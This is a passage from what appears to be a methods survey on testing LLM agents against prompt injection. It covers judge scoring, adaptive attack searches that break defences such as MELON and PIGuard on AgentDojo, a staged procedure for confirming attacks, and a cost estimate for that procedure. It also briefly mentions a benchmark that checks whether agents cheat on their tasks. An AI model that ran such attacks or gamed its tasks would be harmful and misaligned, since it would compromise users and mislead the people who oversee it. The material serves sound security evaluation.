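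Petri had the same token budget for the user's side and the target model, so most of the improvement over it came from trying more branches, not from choosing well among them. The probe did about as well as the judge's forecast with a fraction of the compute. On the largest model, the forecast's advantage over random choice was small enough to be due to chance.

No human checked the results, so they don't show that either method finds more real misbehaviour. The probe was trained on a judge's scores and may have learned some of the judge's errors, and a judge's highest score also decided the outcome. Taking the highest score from many replies favours errors that raise the score. This bias should affect the last three rows of the table about equally, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the scores themselves.

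Jao and Lampinen describe a useful check on whether the judge is reacting to the attacker's side of the conversation. They remove all of the target model's replies and ask for a score, which should be close to zero. They leave agents to future work, but an attack tester can run the same check by removing the agent's response. Outside testers can't use the probe on a commercial service, because they can't get the model activations it needs.

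He et al. tested whether their own defence, AttriGuard, would hold up against attackers who adapt to it. They drew 61 scenarios at random from AgentDojo and allowed 200 runs on each, testing every candidate attack with a full run. After each run, code checked whether the attack had succeeded. A language model then read the result, the log and information about what the defence had blocked, and gave a score from 0 to 10 with a short explanation. The search used this feedback to write new candidates. The attack success rate (ASR) is based on the code's check rather than the language model's score, so a generous score can waste runs without creating false successes.

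These are the results with Gemini 2.5 as the agent's model. "Fixed attack" means a standard attack that wasn't adapted to the defence.

| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search with 200 runs | ASR, search with 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

A tester who used only the fixed attack would have rated MELON as equal to AttriGuard. The search found a difference between them, using up to 12,200 full runs per defence. At 5.6 cents per run (see the section on costs), that is at most $683, so full runs for every candidate can be affordable when the runs are short. Increasing the limit to 500 runs added little, except against MELON.

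The 6.6% rate is 4 of 61 scenarios, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 16%. A scenario counts as broken if at least one of its 200 runs succeeds, so the rate doesn't show how often the winning attack would work again.

**Forecasts corrected by a few runs.** Wang and colleagues search for good workflows, which are programs that combine several model calls to answer questions or write code. The usual method runs every candidate on all the validation questions. Their method, SCALE, does this for a few rounds and then asks the model that writes the workflows to predict the accuracy of each new workflow. It also runs each new workflow on 1% to 3% of the questions. If the prediction is close to the measured accuracy, SCALE keeps it. Otherwise, SCALE moves the prediction towards the measured value.

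Compared with running everything, SCALE used between 54% and 83% fewer tokens on six benchmarks, and the final workflows were 0.61 percentage points less accurate on average. The predictions alone were almost useless for ranking:

| Score | Correlation with full results | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 0.05 | 5 points |
| A few runs alone | 0.68 | 22 points |
| SCALE's combination | 0.52 | 16 points |

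The prediction had the smallest average error because it was close to the typical accuracy of all workflows, but it didn't separate good workflows from bad ones. A judge has the same problem if its average ASR is right but its ranking of attacks is wrong. The few runs had large errors but gave the most accurate ranking of the workflows. In the searches, though, combining the prediction with the few runs led to better workflows than the few runs alone on five of the six benchmarks.

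SCALE's small loss in accuracy probably depends on the type of search. Wang and colleagues show that the best few workflows in such a search perform almost equally well, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. Attack candidates differ much more, since most fail completely. A few runs per candidate could also miss an attack that works 5% of the time. The advice to check forecasts against some real runs during the search should still apply to attacks, because a forecast with a small average error can still be no better than chance at choosing candidates.

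### A staged procedure

A tester can combine a cheap score with full runs so that each stage exposes errors from the one before:

1. Score the first response of every candidate with the judge.
2. Give a full run to every candidate on the shortlist, and also to a random sample of the candidates that the judge rejected.
3. Test the best confirmed attacks on new scenarios, with several new runs on each, and have something other than the search's own scorer decide the result.

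| Check | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Full runs of the shortlist | The judge misread the response, or the agent didn't finish the attack |
| Full runs of a random sample of rejected candidates | The judge missed an attack, or the agent obeyed later in the run |
| New runs on the same scenario | The attack worked once by luck |
| New scenarios | The attack works only on the scenarios in the search |
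| A different scorer | The attack exploits an error in the search's scorer |

When a shortlisted attack fails its full run, a person has to read the first response to tell whether the judge scored it wrongly or the agent didn't finish the attack.

Testers can easily forget to check the rejected candidates, because nothing about them looks wrong. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of whether agents cheat on their tasks, manually audited 50 runs that its automatic classifier had flagged and 50 that it hadn't. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs was a missed case. However, finding no misses in 50 runs is compatible with a miss in up to 6% of unflagged runs. If the classifier flagged only 5% of all runs, it could have missed more than half of the cheating. The sample of rejected candidates therefore has to be large when successes are rare.

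New runs matter most when the differences between candidates are small. Ahamed (2026), in *Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?*, used DSPy, a tool that improves prompts automatically, on an agent and then attacked the agent in AgentDojo. An LLM judge scored ordinary tasks during optimisation, but AgentDojo's own checks scored the final test, so prompts couldn't do better in the test by exploiting flaws in the judge's scoring. In the first run, one optimisation method seemed to do better than another. After two more runs with different random seeds, that method had the lowest security of the three tested on the harder attack, resisting 9 of 15 attempts (60%) compared with 11 of 15 (73%) for each of the other two. With only five user tasks per run, the new order may also be due to chance, even though the final test used a separate scorer.

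Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, separates the search from the verdict in a similar way, according to its documentation. Each attack strategy has a lightweight check, with its own threshold, that determines when to stop. A judge then reads the entire conversation, including any record of tool calls, and gives the final score, from 0 (refused) to 1 (full compromise). By default, a score of 0.3 counts as a breach, even if the agent only engaged with the attack and didn't commit the violation. The documentation recommends 0.7 for counting only substantial compromises. A separate judge is only a partial safeguard if it shares the first check's errors. When testers use several judges, the toolkit also reports the highest of their scores and counts a breach if any judge finds one. If two judges each had a false positive rate of 5% and their errors were independent, their combined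 rate would be nearly 10%.

### A worked budget

Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidate attacks for a long task. As in the section on costs, a full run costs $1.50 and a first-response score costs 50 cents. If every candidate got one full run, 200 (2%) would succeed. From first responses, the judge flags 70% of those 200 and 5% of the 9,800 that would fail, for a total of 140 + 490 = 630 candidates.

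| Step | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score first responses | 10,000 | $5,000 |
| Full runs of all marked candidates | 630 | $945 |
| Full runs of randomly chosen rejected candidates | 400 | $600 |
| Second full run of the confirmed attacks | 140 | $210 |
| Final test: 10 attacks, 20 new scenarios, 5 runs each | 1,000 | $1,500 |
| Two people each label 200 of the final runs | 200 | $600 |
| Total | | $8,855 |

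The first-response scores alone would give an ASR of 6.3%, more than three times the true rate. Full runs of the 630 marked candidates find 140 real successes, a precision of 22%. Suppose three of the 400 sampled rejected candidates also succeed, or 0.75%. The tester applies that rate to all 9,370 rejected candidates and estimates that the judge missed about 70 successes, which gives an ASR of (140 + 70)/10,000 = 2.1%. The 95% interval runs from 1.5% to 3.4%, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the three successes in the rejected sample.

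The second run separates reliable attacks from ones that succeeded by chance. Suppose the 200 successes come from 1,100 weak candidates that each work 10% of the time and 100 strong candidates that each work 90% of the time. The weak candidates produce 110 successes and the strong ones 90. If the judge marks 70% of the successes in each group, the 140 confirmed attacks consist of 77 weak ones and 63 strong ones. In a second run, about 8 of the weak ones and 57 of the strong ones succeed again. For $210, the tester raises the share of strong attacks from 45% to 88%.

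The final test measures how well ten of these attacks work on scenarios not used in the search, with human labels as the independent measure of success. Reporting only the best attack's success rate would bring back the selection problem, so the tester should report all ten rates or test the best one again on another set of runs.

Giving every candidate a full run, followed by the same second run and final test, would cost $17,400. The staged procedure costs about half as much but misses 60 of the 200 successes. If each run cost 5.6 cents and each first-response score cost a third of that, the saving would shrink to about $320, because human labels would make up most of the cost. For tasks as short as AgentDojo's, it would probably be better to give every candidate a full run.
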